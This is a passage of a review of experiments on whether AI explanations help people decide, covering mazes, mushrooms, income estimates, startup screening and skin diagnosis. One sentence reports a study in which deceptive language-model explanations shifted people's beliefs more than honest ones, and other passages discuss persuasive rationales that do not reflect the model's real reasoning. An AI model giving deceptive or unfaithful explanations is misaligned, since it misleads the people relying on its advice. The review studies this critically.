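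After seeing counterfactuals, people got on average 0.31 more decisions right out of four (p = 0.002). Most of this gain came from people who believed the AI was only 63% accurate, whose average rose from 2.39 to 2.84. Among those who believed it was 96% accurate, the average rose only from 1.70 to 1.85. Feature attributions and rules produced no significant gain. People nevertheless found counterfactuals the least satisfying of the three explanations.

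Some of the gain with counterfactuals may come from having a second chance to think, because everyone had one and no group reconsidered without an explanation. Among people who believed the AI had the lower accuracy, the gain was not much smaller with feature attributions (0.32) than with counterfactuals (0.45), and the study did not test the difference.

Chae and colleagues also reported that people made better first decisions when they thought the AI was less accurate, perhaps because they were more critical. Almost all of this difference comes from the people who were going to see counterfactuals. They averaged 1.70 correct first decisions with the high-accuracy label and 2.39 with the low-accuracy label. In the other groups, the averages for the two labels were close (2.14 against 2.13, and 2.27 against 2.39). None of these people had seen an explanation yet, so the type they were about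 to see can't have caused the pattern. Chance differences between small groups are a more likely cause.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The experiments on dates and incomes compared forms of information that differ in much more than whether they describe what the AI does or how it works.

| | Outcome feedback | Confidence score | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it arrives | After the decision | Before the decision | Before the decision |
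| How much there is to read | One result per case | One number | A bar for each fact |
| What people can learn | How accurate the AI is, how accurate they are, and how to do the task | How sure the model is about this case | Which facts moved the prediction |
| What people have to do with it | Remember results and find a pattern | Compare it with their own chance of being right | Judge whether the weights make sense |

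Feedback has an especially large advantage because people also learn from it about the task and their own performance. In the first dating experiment, the feedback screen showed each person's score next to the AI's. Someone who improved might have learned when to follow the AI, or just which couples tend to meet again. A bar chart doesn't show the right answers, so people can't learn the task from it in the same way.

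A bank that wanted a fairer test could assign its loan officers at random to four groups. One would see only the AI's recommendations, one would also see a behaviour description, one would see a feature attribution instead, and one would see both. Everything else should be the same for all four groups:

- **The AI and its mistakes.** All the officers should judge the same applications with the same recommendations. Chae and colleagues first considered using two models that really differed in accuracy, but found that the explanations then differed too. This is why they kept one model and changed only the label.
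- **What people already know.** Either everyone or no one should get outcome feedback, practice and the AI's overall accuracy.
- **Time and effort.** Both kinds of information should arrive before the decision and take about as long to read. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), a hiring experiment, people who saw no reasoning instead saw a message that the AI was thinking. All the participants therefore knew that the AI could reason, and only some could read the reasoning.
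- **The clue to the AI's mistakes.** If the behaviour description warns about new businesses, the chart should make it possible to infer the same weakness. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) took this kind of care with two forms of output-focused information. When one group saw high confidence for a case, another group saw that the AI had high accuracy on similar cases.

The officers would also need to be better than the AI on some applications, so that always following the AI is not the best policy. The researchers should report decisions separately for right and wrong recommendations, and compare the two kinds of information directly.

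Such a test needs enough officers to detect a difference in accuracy. Suppose each officer judges 20 applications and the officers' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The bank would need about 90 officers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. With nine per group, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more.

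Matching the clues shows which form people use better when both contain the same information, but in practice the two forms often contain different information. A behaviour description usually requires repayment records, while a feature attribution is available on the first day. Many attributions contain no clue to the model's mistakes, so an experiment that chooses only the useful ones would make attributions look better than they are. A bank deciding what to buy would learn more from comparing the best description and the best chart it could produce for the same money.

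### The closest recent experiments

None of the closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 meets all these conditions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which everyone saw the AI's verdict and its confidence score. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the uncertainty, and a third no explanation. Because all three groups saw the same output-focused information, the experiment can show what an explanation adds to a confidence score but not whether it could replace one.

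*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) comes closer to the four-group design. It varied whether people saw the AI's advice as a single combined answer or broken down into parts, and whether they also saw a prose explanation. The explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with the breakdown. This gain came from people following more of the correct advice, not from catching more errors. Participants corrected 40.0% of the AI's wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them.

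The most direct recent comparison is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which tested probabilities against several kinds of explanation with the AI's accuracy fixed at 60%. On visual puzzles, people were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with the AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw probabilities, a written rationale or a heatmap of the important parts of the picture. But the rationales came from a different AI than the probabilities and heatmaps, so the groups may not have seen the same AI mistakes.

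A second task used logic questions from the US law school admission test. The same language model made the predictions for all four groups, which had 20 people each.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Rationale by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
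| Rationale by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this experiment, an explanation clearly helped people more than output-focused information did. Only people shown the language model's rationales did better than the AI alone, and they did significantly better than every other group. People shown probabilities would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

The groups are small, and the two forms again differ in content. A probability shows only how sure the model is, while a rationale for a logic question sets out an argument, and a reader can check each step against the text of the question without knowing how the model works.

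## Experiments on explanations people can check or learn from

People may not bother to check an explanation even when they can. A loan officer could compare every number on a chart with the applicant's file, but that might take as long as deciding the case herself. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

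Earlier researchers often blamed overreliance on biases such as anchoring, or on explanations that made people trust the AI too much. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as the result of a choice. People can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort but is sometimes a mistake, or they can engage with the task by solving it alone or checking what the AI offers. On this view, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving.

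In many earlier experiments, the AI's explanations did not make its answers easier to check. In one, people judged photographs of food, and the explanation broke the meal down into ingredients. Checking the ingredients took about as much effort as judging the meal.

### What a check is worth

The account has no formula, but an example with invented costs shows how it works. Suppose a correct answer to a maze earns 50 cents, and an AI is right 80% of the time. Solving a hard maze takes effort that a person values at 10 cents, and always gives the right answer. Tracing a path that the AI has highlighted takes 1 cent of effort. If the path turns out to be impossible, the person solves the maze from scratch. Then

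net gain from checking = reward − cost of checking − (chance that the AI is wrong × cost of solving)

For the hard maze, this is 50 − 1 − (0.2 × 10) = 47 cents. The table compares this maze with an easy maze that takes 1 cent of effort to solve and a hard maze whose explanation takes 8 cents of effort to follow.

| Maze and explanation | Accept the AI's answer | Solve it alone | Check the explanation |
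|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 40 cents | 49 cents | 48.8 cents |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 40 cents | 40 cents | 47 cents |
| Hard maze, explanation that is hard to follow | 40 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |

The explanation is useful only in the second row. In the easy maze, people do just as well without it, and in the last row they may as well accept whatever answer the AI gives.

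### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five studies. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the one that could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

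The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 × 10 squares) or medium ones (25 × 25). In large mazes (50 × 50), it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy.

The researchers had also expected a reduction in the medium mazes, and suggested afterwards that these were not hard enough. That is plausible, but their explanation gives no way to tell in advance how hard a task must be, so researchers could use it to explain away many failures of this kind.

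In the second study, 170 new people got the path as written directions, such as "left, left, up". The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path but were much harder to follow. People who read them overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who had no explanation. The researchers reused the highlighted-path group from the first study, so they did not randomly assign everyone at the same time.

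The third study made the AI's errors more obvious. For 16 people, the path stopped when it hit a wall, and for 15 others, it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the blue group followed a wrong answer. The sample was tiny, and the result also has a practical problem, because software that can tell when a path crosses a wall could reject the AI's answer automatically instead of leaving a person to find the error.

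In the fourth study, the 114 participants overrelied less when a correct answer to a large maze earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance.

In the fifth study, 76 people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, but the pattern fits the account.

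These studies are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Every correct answer came with a valid path and every wrong one with an impossible path, so people who checked carefully could always find the error. Real explanations are rarely this reliable. The researchers also withheld the AI's accuracy, and no group received a behaviour description, so the studies can't show whether output-focused information would have worked as well.

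### Answers that people can verify

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argued more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify whether the AI's answer is correct. For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important than whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Two of their examples explain an AI's answer by highlighting text. In one, the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so reading that sentence is enough to check the answer. In the other, the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. That praise may have driven the prediction, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, which someone who reads only the highlighted words would miss.

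If people can verify answers, even a very poor AI can help them. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. People accept its correct answers and handle the other images themselves, so

accuracy together = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × person's accuracy

Someone who is right 80% of the time when working alone would reach 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). With the figures from the maze studies, perfect checking would give about 97% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.835).

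Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer depends on the question. If people have to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit shows only that they can reach that exit. Fok and Weld predict that showing this path wouldn't help much, but showing the shortest path to each exit would.

Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier results to support their argument. In five of them, explanations led people and AI to do better together than either did alone. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations allowed verification in all five of these results and in none of the other 24. In three of those 24, people and AI also did better together than either did alone, but they did so even without explanations.

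The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they made these judgements, and they admit verifiability is a matter of degree. For example, they classified prose rationales for logic questions as not allowing verification, but in the more recent experiment with law school admission questions, rationales from a language model clearly improved decisions.

The maze experiments support the argument only if it accounts for effort. Written directions contain everything people need to verify an exit, and a path through a medium maze is as conclusive as one through a large maze. Yet neither the directions nor the medium-maze paths reduced overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone. An explanation apparently has to save people a good deal of work as well as let them check the answer.

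For many decisions, no explanation could let a person fully verify the AI's prediction. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications with identical details, where one borrower defaults and the other repays. A loan officer could not learn from an explanation which borrower will default. Even if she finds that the model used the wrong figure for an applicant's debts, its prediction that the applicant will default may still be correct, so she has to judge the application herself.

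### Comparing mushrooms

People can check a mushroom's identification more easily than a predicted loan default, but less conclusively than a traced path. They can compare a photograph of the mushroom with photographs of known species, but a photograph can't prove that the mushroom is safe.

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt, picking edible mushrooms and leaving poisonous ones. An app classified each mushroom from a photograph. According to a presentation by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, the researchers intended the app to be right 71% of the time. Some participants also saw a feature attribution and example photographs. Separately, some received a lesson on how the AI worked.

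People who saw the explanations made better decisions, and their trust matched the AI's performance more closely. The lesson had no detectable effect on their decisions. The lesson may have resembled the invented physics in Kieras's experiment, which taught people about the device but not how to use it.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival played the game on tablets while walking through an artificial forest. As in the online study, those who saw explanations made better decisions, but this time the explanations had no significant effect on trust. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a similar benefit for factory workers and radiologists.

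Both mushroom studies presented feature attributions and example photographs together, so we can't tell which helped. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tested them separately in an experiment with 501 people. One group saw heatmaps of the parts of the picture that influenced the model's output, another saw the known mushrooms the model rated most similar, and a third saw visual concepts the model had detected. The similar mushrooms improved decisions most, and the heatmaps seemed less useful than their popularity would suggest.

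The effects varied by mushroom. Explanations helped most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. For example, if the app calls a mushroom edible but the mushrooms it shows as similar have plainly different caps, a player can see the mismatch without knowing anything about neural networks.

### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that AI systems stop giving recommendations and instead point out the most likely options, then let people ask for the evidence for and against each. A doctor might learn that diseases A and C are the most probable, then look at what supports or contradicts each diagnosis. This approach, called Evaluative AI, is meant to help people test their own ideas instead of reacting to the AI's.

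In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested the part about evidence with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age and whether they worked part-time, and estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income. The table shows the average squared error of these estimates. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would give 0.25. The AI's error was 0.178.

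| What participants saw | Participants | Squared error | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (Evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error were not significant (p = 0.154). Four estimates per person give only a rough measure of accuracy, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but there was no sign of one, since the Evaluative AI group had the largest average error. Seeing evidence also made people slower.

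About 63% of the Evaluative AI group opened all the evidence for every estimate. They usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other, which looks more like a routine than an attempt to test an idea.

The mushroom explanations helped and this evidence did not, most likely because the similar mushrooms gave players new pictures to compare with the one in front of them. Kornowicz's evidence was a feature attribution sorted into two lists, with a description in words. It showed people how much weight the model gave to facts already on the screen, and they had no way to check the person's income.

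People who saw both the recommendation and the evidence did no better than people without an AI, so removing the recommendation probably wasn't the main problem. The number of options may have mattered, because with only two possible answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, whereas Miller's doctor has several diagnoses to compare. The AI was also only slightly more accurate than people working alone, which left little room for improvement.

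The same idea worked in an experiment by Le and colleagues. As Kornowicz describes it, people classified house prices as low, medium or high from six features. Showing them evidence for each option led to better decisions than giving them recommendations, and took no extra time. This task had more options and fewer facts than the one above, and people saw some of the evidence without asking for it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences explains the different results.

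### Explanations that people barely read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that people skip explanations. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Most also saw a feature attribution, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

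The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so people had little reason to read on. In general, they spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it didn't. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because checking an answer you already believe seems to offer little gain. It also means that an explanation is unlikely to help people catch an error they share with the AI.

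When people disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds more often if they saw a text explanation than if they saw none. But among people with no experience of AI, text explanations were almost as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right. These people switched to the AI's answer in 77% of the cases where it was right and 73% of those where it was wrong. For people with some experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The researchers did not test these differences between subgroups, so the differences are only suggestive.

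### Teaching people through a contrast

An explanation may teach people how to do a task even if it doesn't help them catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 628 online participants, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people.

One of these people, Natalie, is 62, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists all the reasons the AI recommends pilates. But someone who was about to choose resistance training may wonder what is wrong with that choice. A contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

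To write this, the system has to predict what a person is likely to choose:

1. **Describe the fit.** The system scores how well each exercise suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences.
2. **Learn how people choose.** Online workers choose exercises for other fictional people without help. From pairs of exercises, a simple model learns how much weight these workers give to each aspect of the fit. A second model learns an expert's weights from a specialist's rankings.
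3. **Predict the likely choice.** This is the exercise that scores highest with the workers' weights, leaving out the one that the AI recommends.
4. **Find the difference.** For each aspect, the system calculates how much better the AI's choice is according to the expert:

   advantage = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

5. **Write the explanation.** GPT-4, a language model, turns the differences into prose and adds basic facts, such as what pilates involves.

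The prediction describes the average person, so it will often differ from what a particular participant had in mind. For comparison, one group saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise. Another group first made their own choice and then saw a contrast with that choice.

Participants in these groups made 14 decisions, plus five unaided decisions before and five after. The simulated AI was correct about 71% of the time.

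| Explanation | Correct with the AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | n/a | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

The figures in the last column are adjusted for how well people did at the start. People who saw a contrast with the likely human choice later did eight percentage points better without the AI than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), a gain of less than half a question out of five. The two groups were about equally accurate while using the AI. Contrasting with the likely choice may have worked better than contrasting with a random one, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

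The contrasts did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who used it were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without an AI on the same questions. The design made these errors hard to catch because the exercise offered for comparison was also wrong, and usually worse than the AI's choice.

The test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the learning lasts. The study also had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, and none that got outcome feedback, which might have taught people as much.

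### Whether the useful part is about the model

One way to tell why an explanation is useful is to ask whether it would help as much if it came from someone else. A highlighted path through a maze would, because it is evidence that people can check no matter who drew it. Vasconcelos and colleagues regard the path as an account of how the AI reached its answer, but their AI was simulated and had not searched the maze.

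The exercise explanations come closer to describing a mechanism, because the system calculated them from weights in a model. But the model had learned those weights from an expert, and people needed knowledge about exercise for the later test. They would have learned much less from explanations of a model that picked good exercises through obscure statistical patterns.

Seeing similar mushrooms gives people information about both the task and the model. The examples show what known species look like, as a field guide would, and which species the model treats as similar. A strange set of matches could alert a player that the model is confusing species. The published results of the mushroom studies don't separate these two benefits, so information about the model may have helped.

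Information about the model alone showed less benefit in these experiments. Neither the lesson on how the mushroom app worked nor the weighted facts about income had a detectable effect. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with different kinds of information. One doctor, asked how knowing the model's variables would change what they did, struggled to name an action and then said, "I think I would trust the application more."

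For the bakery loan, a more useful explanation might link each figure to its source document. The officer could then find the wrong debt figure in seconds.

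## Studies of reasons written by language models

People can ask a language model to explain its recommendations. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as intuitive, but argues that explanations in fields like medicine must be faithful, meaning that they reflect the real reasons behind the model's output. A written explanation that doesn't reflect those reasons can still be persuasive.

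### Why persuasive reasons may not be the real ones

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, using probabilities learned from a huge collection of text. Suppose the bank's model has recommended refusing the bakery loan, and the officer asks why. The model continues with words that fit a refusal, such as a remark about the baker's short credit history. It has no record of its own calculations to consult. If it had recommended approval, the same process could have produced equally fluent reasons for approving. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, therefore describe such rationales as plausible narratives that fit the model's output, not as insights into how the model reached it.

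The order in which a model gives its answer and its explanation can also matter. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave a language model facts about a student and told it to answer "pass" or "fail" before explaining. The explanation therefore could not have influenced the prediction, although it may still have mentioned the facts that did.

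The researchers also asked the model for neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. The model made the same prediction in all three styles for 55 of 58 students, and for 56 of 58 people in a second dataset, which covered income. The forcefulness of an explanation therefore did not indicate whether the prediction was right.

Some systems use a language model to put another model's feature attributions into words, so these rationales have a real connection to the prediction. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which people tended to understand a model's reasoning much better from such rationales than from the raw attributions. But the rationales did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with the model's.

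An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if people check it, but they may accept a convincing one without checking. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Making the reasons more persuasive

Marusich and colleagues then tested how the three styles affect decisions in a preregistered experiment with 320 people from Prolific. Half judged whether people in census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether secondary school students had passed a course. The language model, GPT-4o, was right on about three-quarters of the income cases and two-thirds of the student cases. For each task, one group of 40 saw only the model's prediction, and one group of 40 for each style also saw an explanation in that style. The explanations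 appeared word by word to encourage people to read them. Each person made six practice judgements and then 20 more, and learned the right answer each time.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately. Reliance did differ, but it did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and seemed to do so with mildly persuasive ones too. The extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less, perhaps because people found their exaggerated and manipulative language unconvincing.

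Following an AI more often should improve accuracy a little if the AI is usually right, but no such gain appeared. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only the prediction followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. The explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, so people became worse at telling the two apart, which may explain the lack of improvement. The increase in reliance may also have been too small to produce a gain in accuracy detectable with 80 people per style.

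Other exploratory results count against the persuasive styles. People took longer to answer after extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only when the whole text had appeared. The times varied widely from person to person. Of the 160 people who saw no explanation or a neutral one, 49 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 37 of the 160 who saw a persuasive one, but this difference was not significant.

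The explanations had little chance to help in these tasks. Everyone already saw the facts about each student, and an argument about study time and absences can't show whether a particular student passed. Kornowicz's weighted facts about income had the same limitation. All participants also got outcome feedback, so they had another way to learn how far to trust the AI.

GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by the time the paper appeared. Marusich and colleagues gave newer models the same instructions, compared the texts, and concluded that the results would probably be similar. They did not test the newer texts on people.

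### An experiment without human readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case against written explanations, but language models made all 2,730 judgements in its five experiments. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and then stood in for readers without technical training. The results can suggest what to test on people, but they aren't evidence about human decisions.

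The explanations were about forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A conventional machine learning model made the forecasts from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. A standard method calculated how much each input contributed to a forecast, and the two language models turned the results into prose. In an earlier study, texts like these had scored at least 4 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

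In the comparisons below, readers always had the facts and the feature attributions, either with or without the prose. The table shows how often they were right.

| Task | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Repeat this task, with a control group that got the wrong text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
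| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without prose | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast based on false data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. The margins of error are wide, so the prose could have helped or harmed somewhat without the experiments detecting it.

In the second experiment, the control texts were real explanations written for a different week, so they looked right but described the wrong forecast. Readers given these texts answered correctly 45.8% of the time. Their confidence averaged 3.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.95 for readers given the correct text and 3.81 for those given none.

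Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The increase in confidence from the mismatched texts narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between the two kinds of text (p = 0.12) doesn't show that they have the same effect. In the first experiment, adding prose to the attributions and accuracy figures did not significantly raise confidence (p = 0.62).

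The clearest result, in the last row, is that readers recognised only half as many unreliable forecasts with the prose explanation as without it (p = 0.0003). The researchers had given the forecasting model false figures for recent electricity use, too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The explanation correctly described how the model had used these figures, but it made a bad forecast sound sensible.

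With normal data, the readers correctly called the forecasts reliable 95.0% of the time without prose and 98.3% with it. The prose seems to have made them more likely to call any forecast reliable. If half of all forecasts used false data, adding the prose would lower the readers' overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%.

A bank could have the same problem if its model used too high a figure for the baker's debts. A rationale that gave her large debts as the reason for predicting default would be faithful to the model, but it would be a bad reason to refuse her a loan.

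Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the prose. The warning would resemble the red message about apartments with odd layouts, which helped people correct a model's mistakes.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

Lane and colleagues studied written rationales in a real selection process at MIT Solve, an organisation that holds yearly competitions, with up to $1 million in funding, for ventures tackling social problems. In its 2024 health equity competition, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. The researchers counted 72 of the evaluators as experts, all of them employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve. The other 156 came from the wider community.

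The evaluators decided whether each proposal was good enough to go on to the next round. Some criteria could be settled from facts, and others were matters of opinion. In one condition, people worked without AI. In another, they saw whether GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the proposal, and on which criteria. In the third, they also saw a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of the three conditions. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

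Lane, Boussioux and colleagues have published several versions of the study. The 2025 conference version and a working paper from the same year are both titled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Wright (2026) quotes the latest version in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, and the technology company Okoone gives some of that version's figures in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*.

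| Version | What people did | How good their decisions were |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 points more often if they saw a rationale | Not among the main results |
| 2025 | People with AI were 19 points more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection | Both AI conditions were better than no AI. The rationale brought no further improvement |
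| 2026 | Decisions matched the AI's about 75% of the time in both AI conditions and 54% without AI | Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with a rationale did not |

The conference version gives the 2025 increase as 19%, and the working paper gives it as 19 percentage points. Percentage points fit the latest figures better, because a rise from 54% to 75% is 21 points but almost 40% in relative terms.

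It is hard to judge the quality of these decisions about which new health ventures should advance because, as Lane and colleagues stressed in the 2024 version, creative ideas have no verifiable right answer. The 2025 working paper used in-depth evaluations by experts as the standard. According to Okoone, the 2026 version classified decisions as right or wrong by comparing them with the judgements of four experts. A better decision in this study therefore means one that agrees with experts, who could be wrong about a venture's prospects.

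In the versions since 2025, adding a rationale to a recommendation did not improve decisions. The versions differ on whether recommendations with a rationale were still better than no AI. The number of evaluators, the competition and the three conditions are the same, so this change probably reflects a different analysis, not new evidence. The changed result is therefore less convincing than one from a second experiment would be.

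Wright's article opens with the stronger claim that explanations may lead people to make worse decisions than recommendations alone. The quoted finding, that recommendations improved decisions and rationales did not, doesn't establish this. Recommendations can produce a statistically significant improvement over no AI, and rationales an improvement just short of significance, even if the two results hardly differ.

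The evidence is stronger that rationales changed the kind of mistake people made. With a rationale, people were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject. They let through fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. Overall rates of agreement with the AI were similar in the two AI conditions, so no one could have detected the problem from those rates alone.

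Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose of the screening. MIT Solve reviews a weak proposal that passes again in the next round, but a rejected one gets no second look. Okoone notes that an organisation checking for fraud may prefer the more cautious pattern. In lending, a rationale that encourages refusals could do harm that repayment records wouldn't show, since they don't cover people the bank turned away.

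People seem to have treated the rationales as a substitute for checking. The 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, found that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", cases in which someone correctly rejects the AI's advice. The 2024 version, however, used records of people's mouse use and found that when the AI recommended rejection on objective criteria, people who clicked more on its advice overrode it more often, particularly if they saw a rationale. But people chose how much to click, and some may have clicked more because they already doubted the AI.

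The difference between criteria fits the argument that explanations help when people can verify them. An evaluator can check whether a proposal lacks required information by looking for it, but has only another opinion to set against a claim that the idea isn't original enough. In the 2024 version, adding a rationale changed how far people followed the AI on the subjective criteria only.

Experts and community evaluators responded similarly in that version. But the experts were people connected with MIT Solve, who did not necessarily know more about the medical or technical side of the proposals.

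The study is unusually realistic, but it covers one competition and one fairly old language model. It used 48 proposals, and rationales can lead people to reject good ones only when the AI recommends rejecting them, so the evidence about this effect may rest on a small number of texts.

### Doctors and the public looking at skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) gives a better indication of how professional knowledge matters. It reports two experiments using skin images, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

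According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, members of the public had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The physicians had to distinguish between eczema, the rash pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. Participants saw one of four kinds of AI help. MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science lists these as a prediction with a confidence level and no explanation, similar images, a heatmap of the important parts of the picture, and a plain-language explanation from a language model.

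Even the simplest version showed the model's confidence, which is output-focused information. The table shows how the AI's help changed accuracy, using figures from DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

| Participants | Prediction without explanation | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Public, when the AI was right | A smaller gain | +13.4% |
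| Public, when the AI was wrong | −14.6% | −21.1% |
| Physicians, overall | +25.8% | +17.7% |

For the public, the explanations increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice. If the percentages are percentage points and *a* is the AI's accuracy, then the average change for people with written explanations is

change in accuracy = *a* × 13.4 − (1 − *a*) × 21.1

On these figures, the AI would have to be right about 61% of the time to do more good than harm. If it were right 90% of the time, people would gain about 10 points overall. Most would be better off, but they would also be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than if they had seen only the prediction.

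The explanations often made members of the public more confident in their answers, including the wrong ones. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be because a vague remark about an uneven colour fits many moles, so someone looking at the picture is unlikely to see anything that contradicts it.

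*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, points out that a patient may later arrive at an appointment already convinced of the AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to diagnose the patient and also talk them out of the mistake.

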